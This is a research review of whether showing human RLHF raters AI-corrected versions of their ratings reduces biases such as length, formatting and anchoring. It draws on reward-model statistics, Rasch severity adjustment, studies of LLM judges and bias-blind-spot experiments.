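# Whether feedback from AI-corrected ratings reduces cognitive biases in human raters

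## What is the proposal, and what would count as success?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. These people, called raters or annotators, have cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement that push ratings in a predictable direction. For instance, a rater may score long answers too high regardless of their content. One proposed remedy is to have an AI compute a corrected version of each person's ratings and show it to that person, in the hope that their next ratings will be better. Much of the strongest evidence on whether this works comes from people who rate other things, such as teachers, examiners and sports officials.

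### How ratings train a model

RLHF starts with comparisons. A rater reads a question and two answers from a language model, and picks the better answer. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, to many thousands of these choices. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two reward scores a and b into a probability:

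P(rater prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the predicted probabilities match what raters chose. In the last step, optimisation, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The raters take no part in that step, but what the reward model learned from them, including their errors, still affects the training through the scores.

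A small lean in the ratings can matter here. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. Where one answer contained a list and the other did not, the human annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. By the formula above, a reward model with nothing else to go on would give lists a bonus of about 0.64, and optimisation would push the language model towards lists for every kind of question. (The answers with lists may also have been better answers. The raw percentage can't settle that.)

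### The proposed loop

Under the proposal, a person rates some answers, and an AI estimates how far bias has shifted those ratings and computes corrected ones. The correction methods range from simple statistics to a language model's judgment. The person sees the original and corrected ratings side by side, then rates again, and the new ratings are used to train the next model.

Developers could correct ratings without showing raters the corrections. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate how likely it is that bias shaped each choice, then give suspect choices less weight when fitting the reward model. Raters who never see the corrections presumably keep making the same errors. Showing them is worthwhile only if raters' later ratings then need less correction, including ratings of answers that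 the AI cannot judge well itself. The drawback is that a rater who has seen the AI's verdict is no longer an independent check on it.

The proposal is one of several ideas for using AI to help people supervise AI. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post by Google DeepMind researchers, describes "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people evaluate outputs that they would struggle to check alone. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether raters with AI assistants tend to ignore the help or follow it uncritically. The proposed feedback loop would fail if raters did either.

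### Bias, noise and what averaging can do

The oldest remedy for bad ratings is to collect more of them and take the average. It works on one kind of error only. For any set of ratings of one item,

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average rating and the true score. Variance measures the scatter around that average, and random scatter is noise. Suppose an answer deserves a 6, and raters give it 7 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. The expected squared error of one rating is 1² + 1.5² = 3.25, mostly from scatter. If 25 raters judge independently, the standard deviation of their average is 1.5/√25 = 0.3, and the expected squared error falls to 1.09, of which the bias accounts for 1. Adding more raters would reduce the scatter further but not the bias.

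That remaining error of 1 is shared bias, which all raters in the pool have in common. Raters also have individual biases. A rater who habitually gives 8.5 to such answers overshoots the truth by 2.5, of which only 1 is shared. Averaging over many raters cancels out individual bias along with the noise. Statistical adjustment can also remove it. For example, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) correct ratings of AI-written summaries for each rater's severity, meaning a tendency to score lower than other raters do on the same items. But if the correction uses the pool's average as its reference standard, the best possible feedback moves this rater from 8.5 to 7, which is still 1 above the true score of 6.

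Quality checks based on agreement have the same weakness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction, so high agreement doesn't show that their ratings are right. Standard RLHF mathematics does little to correct such errors either. As Horter and colleagues explain, developers often multiply the reward gap in the formula above by a fixed "rationality parameter", which sets how erratic raters' choices are assumed to be. This treats every departure from the better answer as random, even when it comes from a consistent preference for long answers.

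Inconsistency also can't always be treated as noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

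### Which biases raters of AI outputs have

Length bias is among the best documented. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read a language model's answers to quiz and exam questions and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The probability that a participant gave more confidence to a correct answer than to a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of the answer, where 0.5 is chance. The language models are old by today's standards, but the experiment measured a weakness in the readers.

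In the same experiments, participants also trusted answers much more when they included "I am sure" rather than "I am not sure". Relying on such wording is reasonable when it matches the model's reliability, and participants told right from wrong answers better once Steyvers and colleagues matched the two. Raters in RLHF have no guarantee that the two match. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that annotators preferred more assertive outputs and that assertiveness distorted how they marked errors.

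Raters also favour answers that agree with them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), summarising earlier work, lists agreement with the user's beliefs among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. The evidence that raters favour jargon is weaker. In the comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose the jargon-laden answer 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

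Anchoring, the pull of a number or verdict that a person has just seen, depends more on how developers arrange the work. Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, warn that revealing information to annotators in stages gives some of it too much weight. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, adds that people who see a text on its own may overrate it because they can't think of a better one. Anchoring has limits, though. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI-suggested labels did not form a strong and lasting impression of the AI's accuracy from the first items.

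This list should be read with caution, because part of what looks like rater bias in a finished model seems to arise after the rating, when the reward model amplifies faint patterns in the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues also built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list format, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair. Averaged over the five features, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with the feature (−0.12), while a strong reward model's scores correlated positively (+0.36). Lists were the exception, because people liked them about as much as the reward models' scores implied. Feedback to raters can at best shrink the patterns in the data, but it can't stop the reward model from amplifying them.

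### The debate experiment of October 2026

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these biases in people who judged AI-written arguments. The experiment studied debate, a proposed form of supervision in which two AI agents argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they filed their hypotheses and plan before collecting the data.

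The team generated 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one speaker accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Four debates were left plain. In the other 64, the team rewrote one speaker's arguments to exploit a bias by building on the facts stated at the opening (anchoring), committing logical fallacies, using jargon, or adding length. The team manipulated the truthful speaker's arguments as often as the untruthful speaker's, so that the analysis could separate the manipulation's influence from the speaker's correctness. Six language models then judged every rewritten debate, and the team kept only versions that moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. This screening probably makes the manipulations stronger than ordinary wordiness or jargon.

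Each participant judged one debate and received a fee, plus a bonus for naming the culprit. Of the 400 people who finished, the team excluded 29 for reading implausibly fast and 2 for failing a question about the story. Of the remaining 369, 297 had read a manipulated debate. They chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker's arguments were manipulated, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker's were. The average shift towards the manipulated side is half of that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2; p = .002).

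| Manipulation | Participants | Shift towards manipulated side (points) | 95% interval | p, corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | .315 |
| Logical fallacies | 76 | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | .401 |
| Jargon | 75 | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | .401 |
| Length | 72 | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | .209 |

All four estimates are in the same direction, and none is statistically significant on its own. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this general kind of rhetoric influences judges, but it does not show whether any one form of it, such as jargon, does so by itself.

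In the pooled results, the 72 people who read plain debates chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than people did when the first speaker was manipulative. With so few readers this may be chance, but the case for an effect depends on comparing the two manipulated groups with each other. Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order never varied within a story, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been harder. The team lists its departures from the registered plan, including the cut-off for reading speed, a halved bonus and a dropped comparison between human and AI judges.

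After giving their verdicts, 88 of the 297 participants correctly named the manipulated side. They had sided with it less often than the others had (48% against 63%), yet they were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). The manipulative speaker was the truthful one half the time, so distrusting that speaker lost as many right answers as it gained. Because the question came after the verdict, people who had already rejected a side may also have been more likely to call it biased. On either explanation, a rater can lean less towards a bias and still judge no more accurately, which is the finding most relevant to the proposal.

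### Four tests of success

Saying that feedback to raters "worked" can mean several things, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others. Four tests distinguish these meanings.

1. Revision: the rater changes the rating of the very item on which the AI showed a correction.
2. Unaided performance: the rater does better on an unaided test, which consists of new items with no correction in view.
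3. Persistence: the gain lasts after the feedback stops.
4. Independent standard: the gain appears against a reference standard that does not come from the correcting AI.

Revision is the easiest to measure, but anchoring alone can produce it. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people saw a system's assessment before confirming or modifying it. They usually agreed, even when the system was wrong. A rater who changes a 7 to a 6 because the AI's 6 is on the screen may have learned nothing. If the 6 is right, the data improve, but the developer could have taken that rating directly from the AI.

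In an unaided test, raters score answers without seeing the corrected rating. If the feedback concerned padded answers, they score new answers, some padded and some not, and are compared with raters who had no feedback, since practice alone may help. How long the improvement lasts also matters, because if it faded within days, raters would need the AI's corrections permanently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists drift in annotators' labels over time among the common faults of preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits as the remedy.

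A rater can pass all of these and still be wrong. For example, the correcting AI might penalise length too harshly and give a 5 to the earlier answer that deserves a 6. A diligent rater who had given it a 7 would then learn to give it a 5. The rater's error measured against the AI would fall from 2 to 0, but the true error would still be 1, with the rating now too low instead of too high. If the new ratings are used to train the next correcting AI, they may entrench the mistake.

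Only an independent standard can reveal this, such as an answer key, a known culprit, or a panel of experts who never saw the AI's verdicts. No such standard is available for many of the outputs that people rate. AISI assumes in its problem statement that every output has a true quality that someone could in theory know, which is plausible for computer code. But on questions of value, Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always have a stable preference that a correction could recover.

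## How can an AI tell that a rating is biased and compute a corrected one?

An AI cannot tell from a single rating whether it is biased. If a rater gives an answer 7 out of 10, the answer may deserve it, the rater may be generous, or the rater may favor long answers and this one is long. To distinguish these explanations, the AI has to compare the rating with other people's ratings of the same answer, the rater's record on items with known answers, the features of everything the rater has scored, or a language model's assessment. The comparison it uses determines which biases it can correct.

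### Adjusting for severity with the Rasch model

Examination boards have long had to deal with examiners who mark harder than their colleagues. A standard tool for this is the many-facet Rasch model, which explains each rating by four quantities:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score one step lower. The item's quality is θ, the criterion's difficulty is δ, the rater's severity is ρ, and the threshold for moving up to score k is τₖ. The model includes difficulty because high scores may be harder to earn on accuracy than on coherence. All four parameters are on one scale, measured in log-odds units called logits.

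Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between a 5 and a 6 is 0.5. For a rater of average severity (ρ = 0), the log-odds of giving a 6 rather than a 5 are 0.5, so a rater choosing between the two has a 62% chance of giving the 6. For a harsher rater (ρ = 1), the log-odds are −0.5 and the chance is 38%.

Software finds the values of θ, δ, ρ and τ that best reproduce the record of who gave which score to which item on which criterion. This works only if raters score some of the same items. If one rater scores the first hundred answers and another scores the next hundred, the first rater's low scores could come from harshness or from a poor batch of answers. The corrected rating, sometimes called a fair score, is the model's prediction of the score that a rater with zero severity would give, where zero is the average severity in the pool.

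The adjustment can change a candidate's result. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, applied the model to a German language test for foreign applicants to German universities. Two trained examiners scored each essay. One candidate had a raw average of 4.50, just enough for the top level, but both examiners were among the most lenient, so the fair score was 4.03. Another had a raw average of 4.33 from a pair that included the harshest examiner, and a fair score of 4.65, so the adjustment would have swapped the two candidates' levels. It would have changed the writing level of 13.5% of the 1,359 candidates.

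*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the same model to ratings that OpenAI had published from an early RLHF project. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, giving 6,312 ratings. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 language-model set-ups, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. The analysis found that three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale, which the analysis could detect because it gave each rater separate thresholds.

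The adjustment also changed the ranking of the models. On raw averages, the best language model was trained without human feedback. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both that model and the human-written summaries.

One reason to doubt the new ranking is that the researchers could not fit one model to all 19 sources. They fitted one for each, and each fit has its own zero point, so comparing sources assumes that the zero points match. Also, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they rated, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's scores by a similar amount and left the order much the same. Many summaries had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept. It shows that people who rate AI outputs differ in severity, but without an outside standard it can't show that the adjusted ranking is more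 accurate.

The model also relies on strong assumptions about raters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the basic version treats all raters as equally consistent, and that even more flexible versions usually give each rater one fixed severity, regardless of what they are rating or how far into the session they are. In the summarisation data, the severity estimates for some raters varied from one source to another, though small samples may explain part of that. Where severity varies, one correction per person will be too large for some items and too small for others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest giving raters the estimates as feedback, as examination boards do, but raters would then be acting on an average that might fit few of their actual ratings.

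### Recalibrating stated probabilities

Some tasks ask raters for a probability, such as the chance that an answer is correct. A rater's probabilities can be too low across the board, or too close to 0% and 100%. The linear-in-log-odds function corrects both faults:

logit f(p) = α · logit p + β, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

The stated probability is p, and the corrected one is f(p). The constant β moves all of a rater's probabilities up or down. The constant α pushes them away from 50% if it is above 1 and pulls them towards 50% if it is below 1.

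If a rater with α = 1 and β = 0.7 says 40%, the logit is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. Adding 0.7 gives 0.29, which converts back to a probability of about 57%, so the correction changes the verdict from "probably wrong" to "probably right". For an overconfident rater with α = 0.5 and β = 0, a stated 90% would become 75%.

To estimate α and β, the developer needs gold-standard items, which have known answers. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) used items that a labelling platform already mixes into the work to score its users. They fitted the function for each rater, then again for the averages of groups of raters. In their experiment with images of blood cells, correcting only the individual ratings sometimes led to more of the rare cancerous cells being missed. Correcting the group averages as well cut the misses sharply.

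Unlike severity adjustment, this method will reveal when all the raters in a pool are too pessimistic, because the gold-standard items have known answers. But the function uses only the stated probability, and for any positive α it never changes the order of one person's judgements. If a rater gives 80% to a padded wrong answer and 60% to a concise right one, the padded answer will still rank higher after correction.

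β also depends on the share of gold-standard answers that are correct. Suppose half of the gold-standard answers are correct but only a fifth of the answers in the real work are. If raters state the same probabilities for the same kinds of answer in both, the fitted β is too high by ln 4, or about 1.4, and the corrected 57% above should have been about 25%. Many open-ended AI outputs have no known answers to fit the function to.

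### Subtracting the weight of an irrelevant cue

To correct a preference for long answers, an AI needs to know how long each answer was. A regression model of the individual rater uses such features to predict that person's ratings:

rating = a + b · quality + c · length + error

The weight c is the number of points the rater adds per unit of length when quality stays the same. The corrected rating takes that part out:

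corrected rating = rating − c · (length − average length)

If c, the effect of length on the rating, is 0.4 points per 100 words and an answer is 250 words longer than average, a rating of 7 is corrected to 6. The same method works for the pairwise choices used in RLHF. The model predicts the choice from the differences in quality and length, and the corrected choice is its prediction for two answers of equal length. Developers already use a similar correction on language models that act as judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) cites the "length-controlled win rates" that Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024.

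In 1923 Henry Wallace used regression to work out which features of an ear of corn had influenced experienced corn judges. Psychologists later applied the method to clinicians. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg reported that a linear model fitted to a clinician's diagnoses was usually slightly more accurate than the clinician. The model applied the clinician's weights in the same way every time, which removed noise but kept any bias in the weights. Correcting that bias also requires deciding that one of the weights should be zero.

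Quality is hard to measure, but the regression needs a separate measure of it. Suppose longer answers in the sample really are better, by 0.3 points per 100 words. Without a measure of quality, the regression will attribute that difference to length, estimate c at about 0.7 instead of 0.4, and lower the ratings of long answers too much. The measure could come from experts, answer keys, or pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths. The developer also has to specify the cues in advance. If long answers usually contain lists, the regression may not be able to separate a preference for length from a preference for lists.

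One person's ratings may also be too few to reveal a bias. Eckes tested whether individual examiners marked men or women more harshly than their general severity would predict. For the essays, 1 of the 58 combinations of examiner and gender was statistically significant. A male examiner had marked male candidates about 0.4 logits too low, but this result was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Either the examiners had no such bias, or the 29 to 206 candidates that each of them marked were too few to show it. A developer who sends each rater a personal bias score would face the same uncertainty, and some raters would receive feedback on a bias they don't have.

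### Asking a language model to rate the item again

A language model can rate an answer using only the answer and the scoring instructions, without other raters, gold-standard items or a list of cues. This makes it the easiest method to apply to open-ended outputs. The model often gives reasons for its rating too, which a developer can show to the human rater. But the method doesn't estimate anything about the rater, so a gap between the model's rating and the human's is evidence of human bias only if the model's is more accurate. Recent evidence gives several reasons to doubt that it is.

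Language models differ in severity, as people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on its scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. Yet the models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a model by its correlation would not notice the difference in severity. Replacing a model with a newer version shifted the scores by up to 133 points. After such an upgrade, raters could get feedback that they had become too harsh or too lenient when their scoring had not changed.

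Averaging repeated scores from the same model made the results more stable but no more accurate, and averaging people's ratings has the same limit. Having people score 30 to 100 of the essays and shifting the model's scores to match removed most of the general offset, but not the model's disagreements with people about particular essays. The corrected scores therefore rest on the human raters' standard. Models do not always differ from people in severity. A 2026 conference paper on school writing, also titled *Judging the Judges*, found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity.

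Cues other than quality also influence these models. Soumik showed five of them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four preferred the formatted version, scoring between 0.40 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing it. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Corrections from any of the four would have pushed the two people from a slight preference towards a strong one. Preferences on length varied, with Llama 3.3 favouring padded answers, GPT-4o neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favouring concise ones. All five models had almost no preference for whichever answer came first, which was once a common bias. All five now have successors, and some of these biases may have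 faded.

A model's bias on sensitive subjects can depend on which group the text is about. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed nine language models on a Rasch scale built from human ratings of social-media comments. All nine were more severe than the median human rater, meaning that they reported signs of hatefulness more readily. They were even more severe when the comment was about Muslims, and generally less so when it was about gay people. Reversing the order of the ten questions significantly changed the severity of the four least capable models. The comments were written by people rather than AI systems, but RLHF raters also have to judge whether text is offensive.

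A language model may also prefer its own writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists this self-preference as a well-documented bias, along with preferences for certain positions, lengths and sentiments. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may rate its own text higher simply for being better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains. In RLHF, the correcting AI may well be closely related to the model whose answers people are rating.

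Developers can hide the person's rating from the AI so that it doesn't influence the AI's own score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight language models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note than without it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the most, by 0.7 points, and its share of texts scored 4 or higher fell by 22 percentage points. A warning to disregard the note did not reduce the effect in the one model tested with it. A person's real rating contains more information than a random number, so some movement towards it could be sensible. But an AI that has seen the rating can't provide an independent check on it.

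### Why ratings alone cannot reveal a shared bias

Suppose a short answer and a long answer both deserve a 6. Every rater gives the long answer an extra point for its length. Ana is average in severity, Ben gives 1 point less than she does, and Carla gives 1 point more.

| Rater | Short answer | Long answer | Estimated severity | Corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 7 | average | 6 and 7 |
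| Ben | 5 | 6 | 1 point harsh | 6 and 7 |
| Carla | 7 | 8 | 1 point lenient | 6 and 7 |

The adjustment for severity works perfectly, but the long answer still gets a 7. The ratings would be the same whether both answers are worth 6 and all the raters add 1 for length, or the short answer is worth 6 and the long one is worth 7. More raters or better software therefore would not help to separate the two explanations. Feedback based on this correction would teach Ben to be less harsh, but it would also reinforce all three raters' belief that the long answer is better.

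A regression has the same problem if the developer measures quality by the pool's average. That average already includes the extra point, so the estimated weight for length is zero for each of the three.

Raters who share a bias tend to agree, so high agreement doesn't show that their ratings are unbiased, and majority voting can even reduce accuracy. Epping and colleagues show that if each rater is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If a misleading cue lowers p to 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.35, compared with 0.4 for a single rater.

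Detecting a bias that all raters share requires information beyond their ratings. In Eckes's study, women's essays scored 0.44 logits higher than men's, which could have reflected a real difference in skill or a bias common to all the examiners. Eckes concluded that the examiners as a group were not biased, because a review of 165 earlier studies had found a slight advantage for women in verbal tasks. There is often no such literature for AI outputs.

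| Method | What it compares the rating with | Effect on a length bias that all raters share |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch adjustment | The pool's average rater | None |
| Recalibration | Known answers | Can correct the overall level, but a padded answer stays ahead of an equally good short one |
| Regression on cues | A separate measure of quality | Removes the bias if length is among the listed cues |
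| AI re-rating | A language model's verdict | Depends on the model's own attitude to length |

### When is a difference an error?

All four methods can detect when a rater departs from a reference standard, but whether the departure is a mistake depends partly on what the developer wants the ratings to measure.

Length, for example, is sometimes relevant to an answer's quality. Besides the padded answers, Soumik's test set contained 25 pairs in which one answer had been cut short. The longer answer was better in these pairs, and all five language models chose it at least 88% of the time. A correction that subtracted points for every extra word would have penalised raters for noticing that an answer was complete. The padded pairs allow a fairer estimate of length bias because their extra words add nothing, but people have to judge whether that is true of each pair.

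Raters can also disagree because an item has more than one correct label. Gautam and Srinath give the example of "social media", which grammarians can analyse either as an adjective with a noun or as a compound of two nouns. They contrast this with annotators who mistake harmless banter for hate speech because they don't know how the speakers usually talk to each other. Feedback could give those annotators the missing information, but it has nothing to correct in the grammar example because both labels are right.

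Differences in values are harder to classify. For example, two people might rate an answer to a user who is thinking of quitting a secure job. One thinks the AI should say plainly that quitting is a bad idea, and the other thinks it should set out the options and leave the choice to the user. The Rasch model may classify one rater as severe, and a correction will then move both ratings towards a middle value that neither rater agrees with.

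Some researchers therefore treat disagreement as information to keep. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes a statistical model that groups annotators with similar perspectives and scores how racist each group considers each text. A developer can then see that one group considers a text racist and another does not, which an average would hide. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) similarly argues that raters with different severities should rate the same comment differently, and that what matters is whether each rater interprets the questions consistently. A feedback loop that taught all raters to give the pool's verdict would remove this information from the data before anyone could analyse it.

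Fairness and the purpose of the rating are both reasons for a common standard. The two candidates for German universities whose levels would have swapped had no reason to accept results that depended on which examiners they happened to get. A conventional reward model gives each answer a single score, so that score reflects somebody's standard, whether or not the developer chose it. Many tasks also have explicit rules. OpenAI's instructions for summarisation raters set a maximum of 5 out of 7 for accuracy if a summary contained anything, however small, that was not in the article. A rater who gives 7 for accuracy to a summary with an invented detail has broken that rule, whatever their values. For such cases, Gautam and Srinath recommend clear guidelines, training, and discussions in which annotators compare their interpretations. Those discussions can also expose a badly written guideline,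 whereas corrections sent to individual raters would just enforce it.

Scores can be held to a common standard without changing the raters. Eckes quotes the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who recommended in 1996 that training should make raters internally consistent, and that test organisers should accept stable differences between them as "a fact of life" and compensate for them statistically. If a developer can subtract a rater's severity exactly, trying to teach that rater to be milder has little benefit and may make their ratings less consistent and harder to adjust. The case for showing raters their corrections is stronger when the error breaks a written rule, or when the raters themselves would see it as a mistake, for example if they learned that they had given the same content more points because it was padded.

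## Do people accept that their ratings are biased when an algorithm shows them?

Raters who see a corrected rating may be tempted to conclude that the AI made a mistake rather than that they did, because people see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. A rater who denies having a bias has no reason to rate differently next time. Experiments from 2024 suggest a partial solution, because people saw more bias in their own ratings when they believed an algorithm had produced them.

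### The bias blind spot

Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross introduced the term in 2002. To measure the blind spot, researchers typically describe a bias, ask people how strongly it affects others and how strongly it affects them, and subtract:

blind spot = bias attributed to others − bias attributed to oneself

For example, a rater might put the influence of length at 5 out of 7 for other raters and 3 for themselves, a blind spot score of 2. That score alone doesn't show that the rater is wrong, since length may influence them less. Error is easier to detect in a group. In a sample of more than 600 US residents, over 85% thought they were less biased than the average American, and only one person thought they were more biased. At most half of a group can be less biased than its median member, so many of these people were probably mistaken.

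Being good at making decisions doesn't seem to help people recognize their own biases. Irene Scopelliti, Carey Morewedge and colleagues found in 2015 that the size of people's blind spots was unrelated to their scores on decision-making tasks. Seniority may not help either. *Biases in ecological research*, a survey of scientists, found that they rated the risk of bias in their own studies much lower than in other people's, and that the gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career ones. The senior scientists may have been right to trust their own methods more, since the survey compared opinions and didn't measure how biased anyone's studies were. Still, a developer who hires experienced specialists to rate technical answers shouldn't assume that they will accept corrections more easily.

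People admit to bias in general terms. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), AI practitioners named their own confirmation bias, anchoring and excessive trust in automation as causes of bias in the systems they build. But a corrected rating is always about a specific case, and *Bias in bias recognition* points out that people can accept that they aren't immune to a bias and still believe it didn't affect them in a particular case.

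In 2007, Pronin and Matthew Kugler attributed the blind spot to people judging others' bias from behaviour but their own by searching their thoughts. A rater who wonders whether length influenced a score may remember thinking about accuracy, not length. That memory feels convincing, but it is weak evidence because biases mostly operate without conscious thought. Pronin and Kugler recorded people saying whatever came to mind as they considered whether bias had affected an earlier answer. The speakers persuaded themselves that it probably hadn't, but observers who had access to the same thoughts were not persuaded.

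If this explanation is right, raters need to see their ratings as an outsider would, as a pattern of behaviour. Asking them to reflect harder on their motives won't help much.

### Ratings under an algorithm's name

Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, tested whether an algorithm can give people that outside view. In nine experiments, participants rated either the skill or trustworthiness of ride-hailing drivers or how likely they would be to rent Airbnb listings. They had relevant information, such as star ratings, the number of trips a driver had made or a description of the property. They also had information that should not have affected their ratings, either a photograph that revealed a driver's age, gender and attractiveness or a name that implied that a host was white or Black.

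*How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (Advanced Science News, 2024), which includes an interview with Morewedge, reports that participants rated the drivers or listings twice. They then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm that had learned from their first round. The researchers told them which irrelevant cue might have affected the ratings, for instance that Airbnb guests are less likely to rent from hosts with distinctly African American names. Participants then judged how much that cue had influenced the ratings in the summary.

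Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own. This held for race, gender, age and attractiveness, and for participants who belonged to the disadvantaged group, such as women judging the influence of gender.

With a real algorithm, some of this difference could come from the ratings themselves, because a model trained on someone's ratings can apply that person's preferences more consistently than the person does, which may make the bias easier to see. The researchers therefore also showed some participants their own ratings, falsely labeled as an algorithm's. Participants still saw more bias in these than in ratings labeled as their own. Since the ratings were the same, only the label could explain the difference.

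Another possibility is that people knew they had been biased but didn't want to say so. To test this, the researchers offered a cash bonus to participants whose judgement of the bias matched that of another participant who had seen the same decisions. This gave anyone who privately recognised the bias a financial reason to report it, yet the difference remained. The result shows that the denials were largely sincere, but it doesn't show which judgements of bias were correct, because the bonus rewarded agreement rather than accuracy.

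Participants didn't regard algorithms as unusually biased. They saw as much bias in an algorithm trained on their own decisions as in other participants' decisions or in an algorithm trained on those. They saw less bias only in their own decisions, when these were labeled as theirs. A developer might therefore get the same effect without an algorithm, by showing raters the work of a colleague who has the same bias.

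The participants most prone to the bias blind spot were also the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves. This fits Pronin and Kugler's explanation, because people can't look inside an algorithm for innocent motives and have to judge it by its output. Morewedge and his colleagues think self-protection also plays a part. In *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* (2024), Morewedge argues that people find it less threatening to acknowledge bias in an algorithm than in themselves, even when the algorithm learned that bias from their own choices.

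### What people corrected

In the final experiment, all participants evaluated their own ratings, which the researchers attributed either to the participant or to an algorithm trained on the participant's decisions. Participants could then change the ratings, and were more likely to do so when they believed the ratings came from the algorithm. These corrections made the ratings less biased.

This is direct evidence that the label affects revision. The researchers chose the misleading names and photographs themselves, so they could define the bias without an AI. Participants worked out the corrections on their own, so they couldn't copy an AI's answer. In the proposed loop, the AI supplies the corrected rating, which makes revision easier but introduces anchoring.

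The experiment does not show that people's later ratings improved. Participants made their ordinary ratings before they saw any summary, and Morewedge describes no later round in which they rated new drivers or listings unaided. Both groups in the final experiment saw a summary and heard which cue might have influenced it, so comparing them shows what the label added, but not how much either group gained over people who saw no summary. Experiments with teachers who learned of their own stereotypes come closer to testing later behaviour.

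What people learn from correcting an algorithm's ratings also may not carry over to their own ratings. If they make the corrections because they can blame the algorithm, they may not conclude that their own habits need to change. A rater could remove the extra points for length from scores attributed to the model, then give the next long answer the same extra points. An unaided rating test after the correction task would show whether this happens, and it would be easy to add.

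The deception also limits the result's practical value. A company that disguised raters' own scores as an algorithm's would have to mislead its workforce indefinitely, and raters who found out might stop trusting all its feedback. A developer could avoid deception by using the regression on cues described in the previous section, which is a small model of an individual rater. The developer could fit it to a rater's scores and then show the rater what it predicts for two answers with the same content, one concise and one padded. If it predicts a 6 for the concise answer and a 7 for the padded one, the developer can truthfully say that a model trained on the rater's own scores gives padded answers higher scores.

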